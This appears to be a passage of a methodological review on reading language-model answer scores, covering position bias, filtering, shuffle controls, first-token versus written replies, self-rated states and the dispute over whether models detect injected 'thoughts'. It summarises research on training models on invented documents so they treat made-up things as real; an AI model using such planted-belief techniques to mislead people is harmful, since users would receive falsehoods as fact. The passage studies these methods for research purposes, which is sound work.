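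With more options, one can reverse the list and rotate it again. If preference and content simply add, the new set of orders should give every option the same score as before, up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring option stayed the same. Before averaging, reversing the list changed the answer on about 33% of questions in both of their 20-option tasks. After averaging log probabilities over all 20 rotations, it still changed 13.8% of answers on one task and 18.3% on the other. The additive assumption therefore fails for these models, but the percentages don't show by how much, because a small departure can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

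This test is useless with two options, because reversing a list of two is the same as rotating it. On a yes-or-no task, the share of changed answers fell from 18.0% to zero, but this result was guaranteed.

Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four options. After averaging over four orders, the normal and reversed lists still disagreed on 19% of questions for the undamaged Qwen3-0.6B and on 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. This is weaker evidence against additivity because they averaged probabilities, which can produce disagreements even when preference and content add.

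This may happen because the model reads the options in relation to one another, and rotation barely changes which options are neighbours. Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the user's original order can't affect the result. That would make the answer reproducible by always using the same arrangement, but any influence of that arrangement on the answer would remain.

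A position preference can also create a false finding about content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models chose between two texts, shown in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less than those of other models. But its choice depended on the order in 72% of the pairs with its own descriptions, compared with 26% of the pairs with other models' descriptions. Each such pair counts as one win and one loss, which pulls the score towards 50%. Among pairs where the model chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions 1.9 points more than those of other models.

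These figures don't prove that the preference itself changed with the content. Even with a constant *b*, order decides the choice whenever *s* is smaller than *b* in size, so a weaker signal about the model's own descriptions would have the same effect. The margins in both orders could distinguish the two explanations, whereas the printed choices are consistent with both.

### Keeping only the correct answers

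Patching studies often discard the questions that a model gets wrong, because an intervention can't remove a correct answer that the model never gave. If the model always answers A, this rule keeps exactly the questions whose correct answer is A. In the four-question example, questions 1 and 2 remain, accuracy is 100% by construction, and AUROC is undefined because no B questions are left.

The filter also makes a shift towards A indistinguishable from a shift towards the correct answer. Suppose an intervention adds 1 to A's logit on every question. On the full set, the logit difference between the correct and the wrong answer rises by 1 on questions where A is correct and falls by 1 where B is correct, so the mean doesn't change. On the filtered set, the difference rises by 1 on every question, so the intervention appears to help the model answer correctly.

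A less extreme preference causes a subtler problem. If *b* is 3.5 and some questions have a strong enough signal to produce a B, the filter keeps nearly all the A questions but only the B questions with *s* below −3.5. Any comparison between the two groups is then between unusually clear B questions and ordinary A questions.

Ovcharov's legal examination items give indirect evidence of how strongly such a filter can shape a set. He removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of eight orders with the question hidden. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, 4.3 percentage points below the score its letter preferences alone would produce. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items. Haiku's low score reflects the filter and is little evidence of how many of the items a model can solve without the question.

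A safer design includes both orders of every question, so that A and B are correct equally often. It keeps or drops the two orders together, using a rule that must not favour either label. One such rule keeps a question if its margin is higher in the order where A is correct. Question 3 passes because its margin is 4.4 in that order and 2.6 in the other, even though the model answers A both times.

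This rule still selects for signal. If a model had no signal, about half the questions would pass by chance, and every one of those would appear to show a signal. The experimenter should therefore report how many questions passed and measure signal strength on the full set. For patching, the rule can instead require a minimum gap between the margins of the source and destination runs, with equal numbers of pairs going from A to B and from B to A.

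### Shuffled answers and separate questions

Every analysis of this kind needs a null check. The experimenter shuffles the correct answers among the questions, repeats the analysis and checks that the recovered signal disappears. This requires no new forward passes, but the repeat must include every step that used the correct answers, such as filtering questions or fitting a cutoff. If a model always answers A, keeping only the questions it got "correct" gives 100% accuracy even after shuffling, which shows that the filtering produced the accuracy.

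The experimenter should shuffle the correct answers perhaps a thousand times and see where the real AUROC falls among the shuffled values, because chance alone can produce a signal in a small set. In the four-question example, there are six ways to assign two As and two Bs, and they give AUROCs of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 0.09 with 20 questions of each kind, and about 0.04 with 100 of each. When the set includes both orders of each question, the shuffle should reverse the correct answer in both orders together, because the two margins aren't independent.

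Shuffled accuracy need not average 50%, or 25% with four options. It averages

$$\sum_k q_k\, g_k$$

where *q_k* is how often the model picks label *k* and *g_k* is how often *k* is correct. This is how Ovcharov calculated what Llama 3.1 8B's habit of choosing A would earn by itself. For GPT-5.6, the same baseline was 25.0%, less than half of its actual score.

His test that moved the correct option through the four places gives a check without shuffling. If a model ignores what the options contain, its accuracy with the correct option in a given place is how often it picks that place, so the four accuracies add up to 1. They added up to 2.01 for GPT-5.6, 1.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.09 for Nova Pro. He could not distinguish Nova Pro's total from chance.

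Passing the null check shows that the margins are related to the correct answers, but not why. Always choosing the option with the most words would get 30.1% of Ovcharov's items right, and shuffling removes this link between length and correctness along with any link that comes from real understanding. Ruling out such cues requires other controls, such as options of equal length.

The experimenter should also fit any correction on different questions from the ones used for scoring. Suppose the margins are unrelated to the correct answers. On four questions, two with each correct answer, choosing the best cutoff after seeing the results would give an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 50% for a cutoff fixed in advance. This inflation shrinks with more questions but grows with the number of settings tried.

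Zhang and colleagues looked for a rule to stop rotating early. When they chose and checked a threshold on the same inputs, it needed an average of 7.3 of 18 rotations. When they chose it on one set of inputs and checked it on another, it needed 10.6. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, combined a rotated multiple-choice score with a second score. Reweighting the two raised accuracy on 500 development questions from 95.0% to 95.2%, a gain of one question, so they kept equal weights.

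If the set contains swapped or rotated copies of a question, all of them belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the experimenter fits and tests the correction on the same content.

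## Do the answer scores reflect what the model says or represents?

Margins that pass the shuffle test can still predict a model's replies poorly, because the scores may rank answers that the model would rarely write. The margins may also fail to reflect the internal state that the question asks about. An experimenter can check for the first problem by comparing the scores with replies that the model writes freely, and for the second by comparing them with a separate measurement of its activations.

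### First-token scores and written replies

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of reading a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The first took the highest-scoring option letter at the first position of the reply. The second had the model write its whole reply by greedy decoding, then used a classifier to identify which option the model chose. They tested six models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

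On 414 survey questions about public issues, the first-token score and the written reply disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, where the prompt asked for only a letter, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. The two readouts can disagree even when their accuracy is similar. The older Mistral model got 51.2% of MMLU right by first-token score and 52.0% by written reply, but the two gave different answers on 15.1% of the questions. Such mismatches would matter in a patching experiment, which follows individual questions.

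In a mismatch, the reply either doesn't begin with one of the scored letters or begins with one but then chooses something else. Refusals are a common cause. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the survey questions, either by choosing an option labelled "Refused" or by declining to answer. It also refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. A first-token score still yields an answer to each of those questions, so it attributes choices to the model that it declined to make. Wang and colleagues also found many mismatches without a refusal.

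The mismatch rate depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the models to start with a letter lowered it for five of the six. Adding a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" worked less well. With that sample question, C had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. A fixed preference in the first-token scores therefore doesn't always appear in the written answers.

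In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which readout was more stable when the prompt changed. The table gives their results for four instruction-tuned models on MMLU. The last two columns show the entropy, in bits, of each model's choices when the options changed order, so a lower value means more consistent answers.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written reply |
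|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Part of the gap came from reading the scores at the wrong token position. Llama 2 began its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the scores slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than the written replies.

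Wang and colleagues also corrected the scores by dividing out the label prior, a model's fixed preference for certain answer letters, which Zheng and colleagues estimate from rotated questions. This helped Mistral, whose scores already agreed with its written answers on most questions. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, whose scores disagreed with their written answers more than half the time, the written answers were still more accurate and less biased towards particular letters than the corrected scores. The correction removes a fixed preference, but it does not fix a score taken at a position where the model isn't choosing an answer.

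One research group ran both studies, on overlapping sets of models from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates may be very different for current models. The problem still appeared in the forecasts that Guo and colleagues requested from the newer Qwen3-4B. Experimenters who rely on first-token scores should measure the mismatch rate for their own model and prompt. About 400 written replies are enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points.

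### Overconfident scores can still be informative

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, using two prompt wordings. Each model wrote a short reply by greedy decoding. A program then found the option letter in the reply and recorded the probability of that token.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. Most of the 14 models were overconfident. The more accurate models were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

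But the probabilities tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The average AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 51.8% for Falcon 7B to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and it rose with the models' accuracy (*r* = 0.83). Plaut and colleagues point out that a model that gives its correct answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8 is miscalibrated, but its probabilities perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones.

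The same can be true of a model with a fixed preference. In the earlier four-question example, A's share was lower on both questions the model got wrong.

For 10 of the 12 open-weight models, the chosen token's probability predicted correctness better than its raw logit did. This may be because a raw logit also includes a shift that is common to all tokens and differs between questions.

These results are compatible with the mismatches. Plaut and colleagues took the probability from the letter in the written reply, so the score and the reply nearly always referred to the same answer. They counted replies without an identifiable answer as wrong and gave them a probability of zero, which raises the AUROC, but most models rarely produced such replies. The signal was also modest for many models, half of which had an average AUROC below 65%, but it still helped decide when a model should withhold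 its answer. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a probability threshold, and withholding answers below it improved the model's total score when wrong answers lost one or two points.

### When the scored answers are improbable

If one option letter has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding will start the reply with it. When the label mass is low, the reply may start with a token that isn't an option letter.

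When the label mass is low, the margin describes how the model would choose if it had to begin its reply with a bare letter. The model might choose differently in its usual replies. Suppose a model opens with "The answer is" 99.9% of the time and then picks B 80% of the time. In the other 0.1% of replies, it opens with a letter, which is A 88% of the time. The first-token margin favours A by 2, although about 80% of the model's replies choose B. The margin looks normal, so only the label mass of 0.1% gives a reason to check the replies.

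Scores can be accurate even when the answer labels get very little probability, as they were for Li and colleagues' vision-language model. The experimenter should therefore compare such scores with written replies before using or discarding them.

Research on what models believe also uses scores renormalised over two words. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied training a model on invented documents so that it treats their content as true. Researchers usually apply this training to a post-trained model. Nutter and colleagues instead train the base model and add the resulting weight change to the post-trained model, which they call grafting.

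To check whether the training blurs the line between fact and fiction, they use prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The belief score is the probability of "real" divided by the combined probability of "real" and "fictional", averaged over several phrasings and system prompts. In Qwen3-14B, the score for the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, was 3% before training, 53% after the usual method and 18% after grafting. Like any renormalised scores, these should be reported with the combined probability of the two words.

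Nutter and colleagues also trained linear probes on unrelated true and false statements and applied them to statements that something exists. As a third measure, another language model graded written replies for the behaviour that the documents were meant to instil. The results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four such behaviours, were:

| Measure (0 to 100) | Before training | Usual method | Grafting |
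|---|---|---|---|
| Belief score for the things the documents invented | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Belief score, real minus made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Linear probe, real minus made-up things | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Trained behaviour in written replies | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

Both the belief score and the probe indicate that grafting does less damage than the usual method. The belief score shows the model becoming more credulous about made-up things, whereas the probe mainly shows it becoming less sure of real ones. The probe's average for real things fell from 76% to 60% with the usual method and to 67% with grafting, while its average for made-up things rose only slightly, from 45% to 50% and 48% respectively.

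The belief score also predicted behaviour poorly. In Llama 3.3 70B, the belief score for the invented things was 94.8 with the usual method and 97.8 with grafting, but the behaviour scores were 74.6 and 42.5. Similar belief scores can therefore accompany very different replies. This doesn't refute the belief score, because the grader looked for the trained behaviour and did not check whether the replies treated the invented things as real.

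### What each remedy changes

An experimenter can raise the label mass by supplying the beginning of the reply, such as "The answer is", so that an option is the natural next token. A similar opening raised the accuracy of one of Minder and colleagues' chemistry-trained models. However, the model can no longer refuse or begin in its own way, so the score measures a forced answer. In a patching experiment, both runs need the same opening, and the readout moves to the end of it. The answer tokens may also change, for instance from "A" to "A" with a leading space.

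Scoring whole answers helps when the options begin with the same token, as Phi-3's numbers did. The log probability of a string is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(t_1 \ldots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

Longer answers tend to score lower because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied. If every token has a probability of 50%, a one-token answer has a probability of 50% and a three-token answer has a probability of 12.5%. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens reduces this disadvantage, but the result no longer measures how likely the model is to write the answer.

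If two strings differ only in their last token, the difference between their log probabilities equals the margin after a supplied opening:

$$\log P(\text{The answer is A}) - \log P(\text{The answer is B}) = z_A - z_B$$

The shared words cancel, so the logits on the right are those at the position after "is". Scoring the full strings also shows how likely the model was to answer in this form. *My Answer is C* tested only first tokens, so it calls for researchers to compare string scores with written replies too.

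Sampling replies and grading them comes closest to what a user would see, including refusals, but the grader has to be reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests on survey answers, simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of replies. A Mistral model identified it in 35% without training and in 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies.

Sampling also adds noise. With 100 replies per question, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing. This noise would hide small effects of a patch. A practical compromise is to compute logit scores for every run and grade replies for a random subset.

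Reporting the label mass does not change the score itself. The reported figures should cover the patched runs too, since a patch can move probability away from the answer tokens. They should also include the low end of the distribution, because a high median can hide a group of questions with almost no label mass.

### Ratings of a model's own state

Even when a continuous score varies and the label mass is high, it can be unclear what the variation measures. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models during conversations to rate from 0 to 9 how happy (which they call "wellbeing"), interested, focused or impulsive they were. They removed each question and its answer before the conversation continued.

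An early version of the study focused on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with another model playing the user in 40 conversations of ten turns. The ratings hardly varied under greedy decoding. The model used an average of only 1.1 to 3.9 different digits, depending on the state. The expected value over the ten digits varied much more, with an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits, compared with 0.03 to 1.10 bits for the greedy ratings.

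Those entropies exaggerate the improvement. Ten digits can give at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of entropy, so Martorell and Bianchi must have sorted the expected ratings into finer bins. Entropy also rises when a score contains more noise, so a higher value doesn't establish that the extra variation is meaningful.

Martorell and Bianchi compared the ratings with linear probes. Each probe was a direction in the model's activations, which they found by telling the model to behave in opposite ways (sad and happy, for example) and taking the difference between its average activations. They applied the probe to the model's response just before the rating question. The ratings and the probe scores had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76. Adding the probe's direction to the activations (steering) also moved the ratings as expected. They concluded that the model could report on some of its internal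 states.

The later version covers eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 conversations, and comes to a much more sceptical conclusion. It measures the association as the number of standard deviations by which the rating rises when the probe score rises by one, with adjustments for changes over the conversation and for differences between conversations. It also applies the probe at a second position, the start of the answer to the rating question. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

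| Rated state | Early version, before the question (rank correlation) | Later version, before the question (association) | Later version, at the start of the answer (association) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The two kinds of number are only roughly comparable, but the drop is too large for the difference in units to explain. Across all eight models and four states, the probe before the question explained 1.0% of the variance in ratings within conversations, and the probe at the start of the answer explained 8.4%.

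The rating question changes the state that the probe measures. Martorell and Bianchi found that the probe score at the start of the rating typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the model's next ordinary response. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the score just as much, so mentioning feelings isn't the cause. Asking how the model had felt while writing its previous response barely helped, since the association with the earlier state never exceeded 0.11.

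The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. Of the four probes, the one for the rated state had the strongest association with the rating in 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, about the 8 expected by chance. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's rating of its focus had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

Several differences between the versions could explain the change in results. One is that the early correlations combine all conversations, so a cheerful topic can raise both the rating and the probe score without either depending on the other. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the later version also reports correlations across conversations at the same stage, which still include differences between topics. These averaged only 0.08 to 0.13 over all models and states, while the corresponding early correlations for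 the 3B model were 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn.

The conversations and the probes changed too. The later probes give less weight to activations that vary a lot within each of the two opposite behaviours, and they use one layer instead of an average over five. The 3B model's interest and focus probe scores rose over the conversation in the early version but fell in the later one. The probes were meant to be the standard for judging the ratings, so their sensitivity to the design weakens the early result. Because so much changed at once, the figures don't show which change mattered most.

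The early version also reported that the link between ratings and probes grew stronger with model size. The average share of variance explained was 0.12, 0.37 and 0.61 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These averages leave out two combinations of model and state in which steering moved the rating the wrong way. Including them gives 0.09, 0.37 and 0.46, a smaller rise. In the later version, the association with the state before the question did not grow stronger with size.

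The ratings could still be meaningful despite the weak associations, because they might reflect aspects of a state that a probe's single direction misses. The later probes do capture something relevant. Martorell and Bianchi tested them by steering the models' responses in opposite directions and asking another model which response sounded happier, more focused and so on. It picked the intended one in 63% to 97% of cases.

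Steering can also lower the label mass without any sign of it in the expected rating. When Martorell and Bianchi steered Gemma 3 1B along its focus probe, only 48% of its answers began with a digit. The expected rating was still defined for every answer and moved by 0.90 points in the predicted direction.

Steering throughout the conversation and the question affects the model's state both before and after it is asked for a rating, so a shift in the rating does not by itself show that the rating reflects the earlier state. Martorell and Bianchi tested the two periods separately in Llama 3.2 3B. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering throughout. Steering only the response before the question moved that response's probe score by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but changed the rating by at most 0.05 points. Steering everything before the question had a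 clear effect only on the focus rating, which moved by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 when steering throughout. The expected rating can therefore be used to study how this model produces a number when asked, but it is poor evidence of the model's state beforehand.

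## Can a general disturbance produce the same shift?

An intervention can shift a model's margin in a consistent direction without carrying any information about the question. If a model strongly prefers No, almost any damage to its internal state weakens that preference, and on a continuous measure this looks the same as evidence for Yes.

### How damage turns into an apparent answer

Suppose the logit of Yes minus the logit of No is −6, and an intervention unrelated to the question halves this margin to −3. Yes's share of the combined probability of Yes and No then rises from 0.25% to 4.7%, about 19 times its old value.

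The final normalisation can cause this. Adding a large vector to the hidden state makes the state longer, so the normalisation scales everything down, including the part that separates the two answers, as in the earlier example with two coordinates.

Halving moves a margin of −6 by +3, a margin of −1 by +0.5 and a margin of +6 by −3. The false effect grows with the strength of the original preference, so models with degenerate answers are most prone to it. In the four-question example, halving reduces the margins of A over B from 5.0, 4.4, 2.6 and 2.0 to 2.5, 2.2, 1.3 and 1.0. On the two questions whose correct answer is B, the logit difference in favour of the correct answer rises by 1.3 and 1.0. An experimenter who tested only such questions might conclude that the intervention had supplied the right answer.

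One can write the shift on question *i*, whose margin was *d_i* before the intervention, as

$$\Delta_i = a - \lambda d_i + g_i$$

Here *a* is a push towards Yes that is the same for every question, *λ* is the fraction of the margin that the intervention removes, and *g_i* is its effect specific to question *i*. Experimenters usually want to measure *g_i*, but they can't isolate it from a single question. A shift of +3 from a margin of −6 fits *a* = 3, *λ* = 0.5 or *g_i* = 3 equally well.

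### The dispute over injected thoughts

This problem is central to a dispute about whether small language models can introspect, meaning report on their own internal states. The dispute concerns a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025). He told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

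Lindsey considered two uninteresting explanations, that the vectors might push the model towards Yes in general or lower its confidence in any answer. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is No, and the rate of Yes answers did not rise. But that rate depends only on the printed answers, and a margin that moves from −12 to −7 still produces No almost every time.

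Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tried a version of the test on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel injected a "cat" vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked about the injection, starting the model's reply with "The answer is". The model still answered no, but the probability of "yes" rose from 0.150% to 0.522%.

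The probability rose much further when the prompt also explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states. Vogel compared this prompt with one that misstated where the injection was, one that replaced the explanation with filler text of equal length, and one that kept the explanation but asked unrelated questions whose answer is no. The published percentages imply these margins:

| Prompt | Probability of yes | Margin before | Margin after | Shift | Share of margin lost |
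|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.150% → 0.522% | −6.5 | −5.3 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Explanation | 0.757% → 53.125% | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 103% |
| Explanation, wrong location | 3.296% → 22.266% | −3.4 | −1.3 | 2.1 | 63% |
| Filler | 0.020% → 4.199% | −8.5 | −3.1 | 5.4 | 63% |
| Explanation, unrelated questions | 0.001% → 0.005% | −11.5 | −9.9 | 1.6 | 14% |

The explanation raised the probability of yes by 52 percentage points and the filler by only 4, so Vogel inferred that the explanation's content mattered, not just its length. But the filler produced a slightly larger shift in logits. The model with the explanation started much closer to a tie, so a similar shift was enough to change its answer.

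The logits also contain evidence in Vogel's favour. The unrelated questions had the most one-sided margins, so a disturbance that removed the same fraction of every margin would have shifted them most. They shifted by only about 1.6, against 5.0 for the injection question with the same explanation, which also doesn't fit a disturbance that shifted every margin equally. The 1.6 is rough because it comes from probabilities averaged over questions, and rounding alone allows anything from 1.1 to 2.4. Even 2.4 is less than half of 5.0. The prompt with the wrong location also produced a smaller shift in both units. The original result with the short prompt is weaker evidence, since its shift of 1.3 is no larger than the one on unrelated questions.

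### Unrelated questions shift too

Victor Godet had already reported the opposite result for other small models in *Introspection or confusion?*, and he raised the same objection to Vogel's experiment. He steered Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, while asking either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. The margins of both questions followed the same pattern as the strength increased, but the injection question's margin crossed zero sooner. At a strength of about 6, the model therefore answered Yes to the injection question and No to the other, which looks like detection. Godet attributed the shared pattern to noise, which pulls a strongly negative margin towards zero. A commenter who repeated the test on Gemma 2 models found that the two margins separated for some concepts, such as "sandwich", and moved nearly together for others, such as "water".

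*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the closest match between the two kinds of question. Across 40 combinations of layer and steering strength in Llama 3.1 8B, the shift on the injection question and the shift on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" had a correlation of 0.999. The average difference between them was −0.006 logits, with an uncertainty of 0.033. This near-zero difference is more important than the correlation, which could be just as high if one shift were always twice the other. For this model and this question, the injection produced a general shift towards Yes and no measurable sign of detection.

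*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open-weight models, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Averaged over the models, the shift on the injection question exceeded the shift on factual questions by only 0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But individual models showed large differences in both directions, including +4.14 for Qwen 1.7B and +3.27 for Llama 3B, and −2.79 for OLMo 7B and −2.83 for Qwen 32B.

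Shrinking margins could produce some of these differences. If an intervention halves every margin, an injection question that starts at −4 shifts by 2 and a factual question that starts at −10 shifts by 5. The injection question's excess shift is then −3, even though the intervention halved both margins. *Introspection or entropy?* plots each question's shift against its margin before the injection and finds that the starting margin largely predicts the shift.

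A general push towards Yes would produce the same shift as shrinkage on questions that start at No, so the experiment also used questions whose normal answer is Yes, such as "Is the Earth round?". Several models moved towards No on these, which fits shrinkage but not a general push towards Yes. Others behaved erratically. Gemma 1B moved towards Yes on both the factual questions and the reversed injection question, "Was this a control trial (no injection)?". Mistral 123B moved towards Yes on the factual questions and towards No on the reversed one. Taking the starting margins into account removed most of these irregularities, but the experiment doesn't establish why the margins shrink.

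### What the controls can exclude

A co-author of the later paper *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) replied that *Introspection or entropy?* had tested something different from Vogel's experiment, because it left the steering vector active while the model answered. Active steering adds noise to the answer and can by itself make the concept's name more likely. *Latent Introspection* removed the vector before the question, as Vogel's experiment had, and tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with nine concepts, 24 prompts and four kinds of unrelated question.

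Factual questions with a clear Yes or No answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the injection question shifted by up to 39.1. The 0.2-point limit doesn't show that the factual questions shifted less in logits. A shift of 5 logits, as large as that of Vogel's injection question, could raise a 0.001% probability of yes to only 0.15%, while the same shift raises 0.75% to about 53%. Vogel's figures do suggest that the factual questions shifted less in logits too.

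Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, started near 50% and shifted by at most 8 points. A general push of 5 logits towards Yes would have taken them to about 99%, so this result is strong evidence against a push of that size. It isn't evidence against shrinkage, because shrinkage would barely change a margin that is already near zero. On questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points and sometimes exceeded the shift on the injection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the injection may interact with the model's uncertainty.

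They also replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same length, which barely changed the probability of yes. The size of the disturbance therefore can't be the whole explanation. But a vector built from real activations may disturb later layers more than random noise of the same length does, so the test doesn't rule out that such vectors generally shift the probability of yes, whatever concept they represent.

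### Larger models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model claimed to detect one when there was no injection.

The control questions varied in how closely they resembled the real one. Steering rarely produced a Yes to plain factual questions whose answer is No, but it did so more often when the question kept the format of the injection test. With the vector added at layer 30 at the highest strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to have hands that it could feel, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

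In another control, the steered model read a conversation with a different model and was asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. At many layers it answered Yes about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald consider these layers biased towards Yes specifically on this kind of prompt. At layers 20 to 35 in Qwen, with the two highest strengths, the model answered Yes much more often when asked about itself, and they consider detection genuine there.

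They first took that gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but later withdrew the claim because the gap depended on prompt length. The prompt about another model was longer, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, the rate of Yes answers also fell at the early layers. With a short prompt about another model, a smaller gap remained at many layers.

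The internal scores are harder to explain as a general disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of yes to no at middle layers was far higher than without steering. On unrelated questions whose answer is No, steering mostly left that ratio unchanged or lowered it. Neither a push towards Yes nor shrinkage predicts this contrast, but it was measured at middle layers, not in the model's final scores.

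A separate attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B failed. The model had to report the injection immediately, name the right concept and remain coherent, and it never did so in 400 trials. This conflicts less with Lederman and Mahowald's result than it seems to. The trials used a reduced-precision version of the model and injected only two concepts, both at layer 84. Lederman and Mahowald found most detections at layer 30, and at layer 80 their Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. The failure is still evidence against the idea that any large instruction-tuned model has this ability robustly.

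### Tests that a preference for Yes can't pass

Godet asked a different question in a follow-up, *Introspection via localization*. He injected a vector into one of five sentences and had the model complete a reply that named the sentence. He injected each sentence in turn, so a model that always named the same one would score 20%. Gemma 3 27B scored 98% at its best layer across 50 predictions, and Godet concluded that small models can introspect after all.

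Hahami and colleagues used the same design and added a test in which two sentences received injections of different strength. They swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for a sentence. At the best combination of layer and strength, Llama 8B located the injected sentence among five about 88% of the time. Averaged over all combinations, its accuracy was only 16.8% with ten sentences, where chance is 10%. In the comparison of strengths it averaged 44.1%, below the 50% it would get by always choosing the same sentence. The high scores therefore depend on choosing the layer and strength after seeing the results.

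Correctly locating the injected sentence also doesn't show that the model recognises the injection as an injection. A commenter on Godet's follow-up asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was abstract, and the model picked the injected one at least as often as when asked about injections. When Godet asked which sentence a model preferred, accuracy fell to chance, so the injection doesn't make a model pick that sentence whatever the question. The results suggest that the model can use the disturbance when the question asks for something unusual.

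Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Introspection or entropy?* asked models whether they detected a thought about one concept, such as oceans, after injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. No model had a significantly larger shift when the concepts matched. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that three open-weight models could not reliably tell changes to their activations from changes to their input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, found evidence against this conclusion. They removed the vector, then asked their model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list. With the best prompt, the scores at a late layer carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the vector's effects persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limitation.

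A general disturbance clearly explains the shift in some small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It does not easily explain all the results from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the largest open models. Researchers still disagree about how much of the shift remains after proper controls, and whether what remains is introspection or a response to anything unusual.

### Controls for a patching study

Activation patching has the same weakness as steering, since a copied activation may disrupt the computation as well as carry information. Each of these controls tests a specific false explanation:

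| Control | False explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The same intervention on unrelated questions | It pushes every question towards the same answer |
| Questions whose normal answer is the opposite one | It shrinks all margins towards zero |
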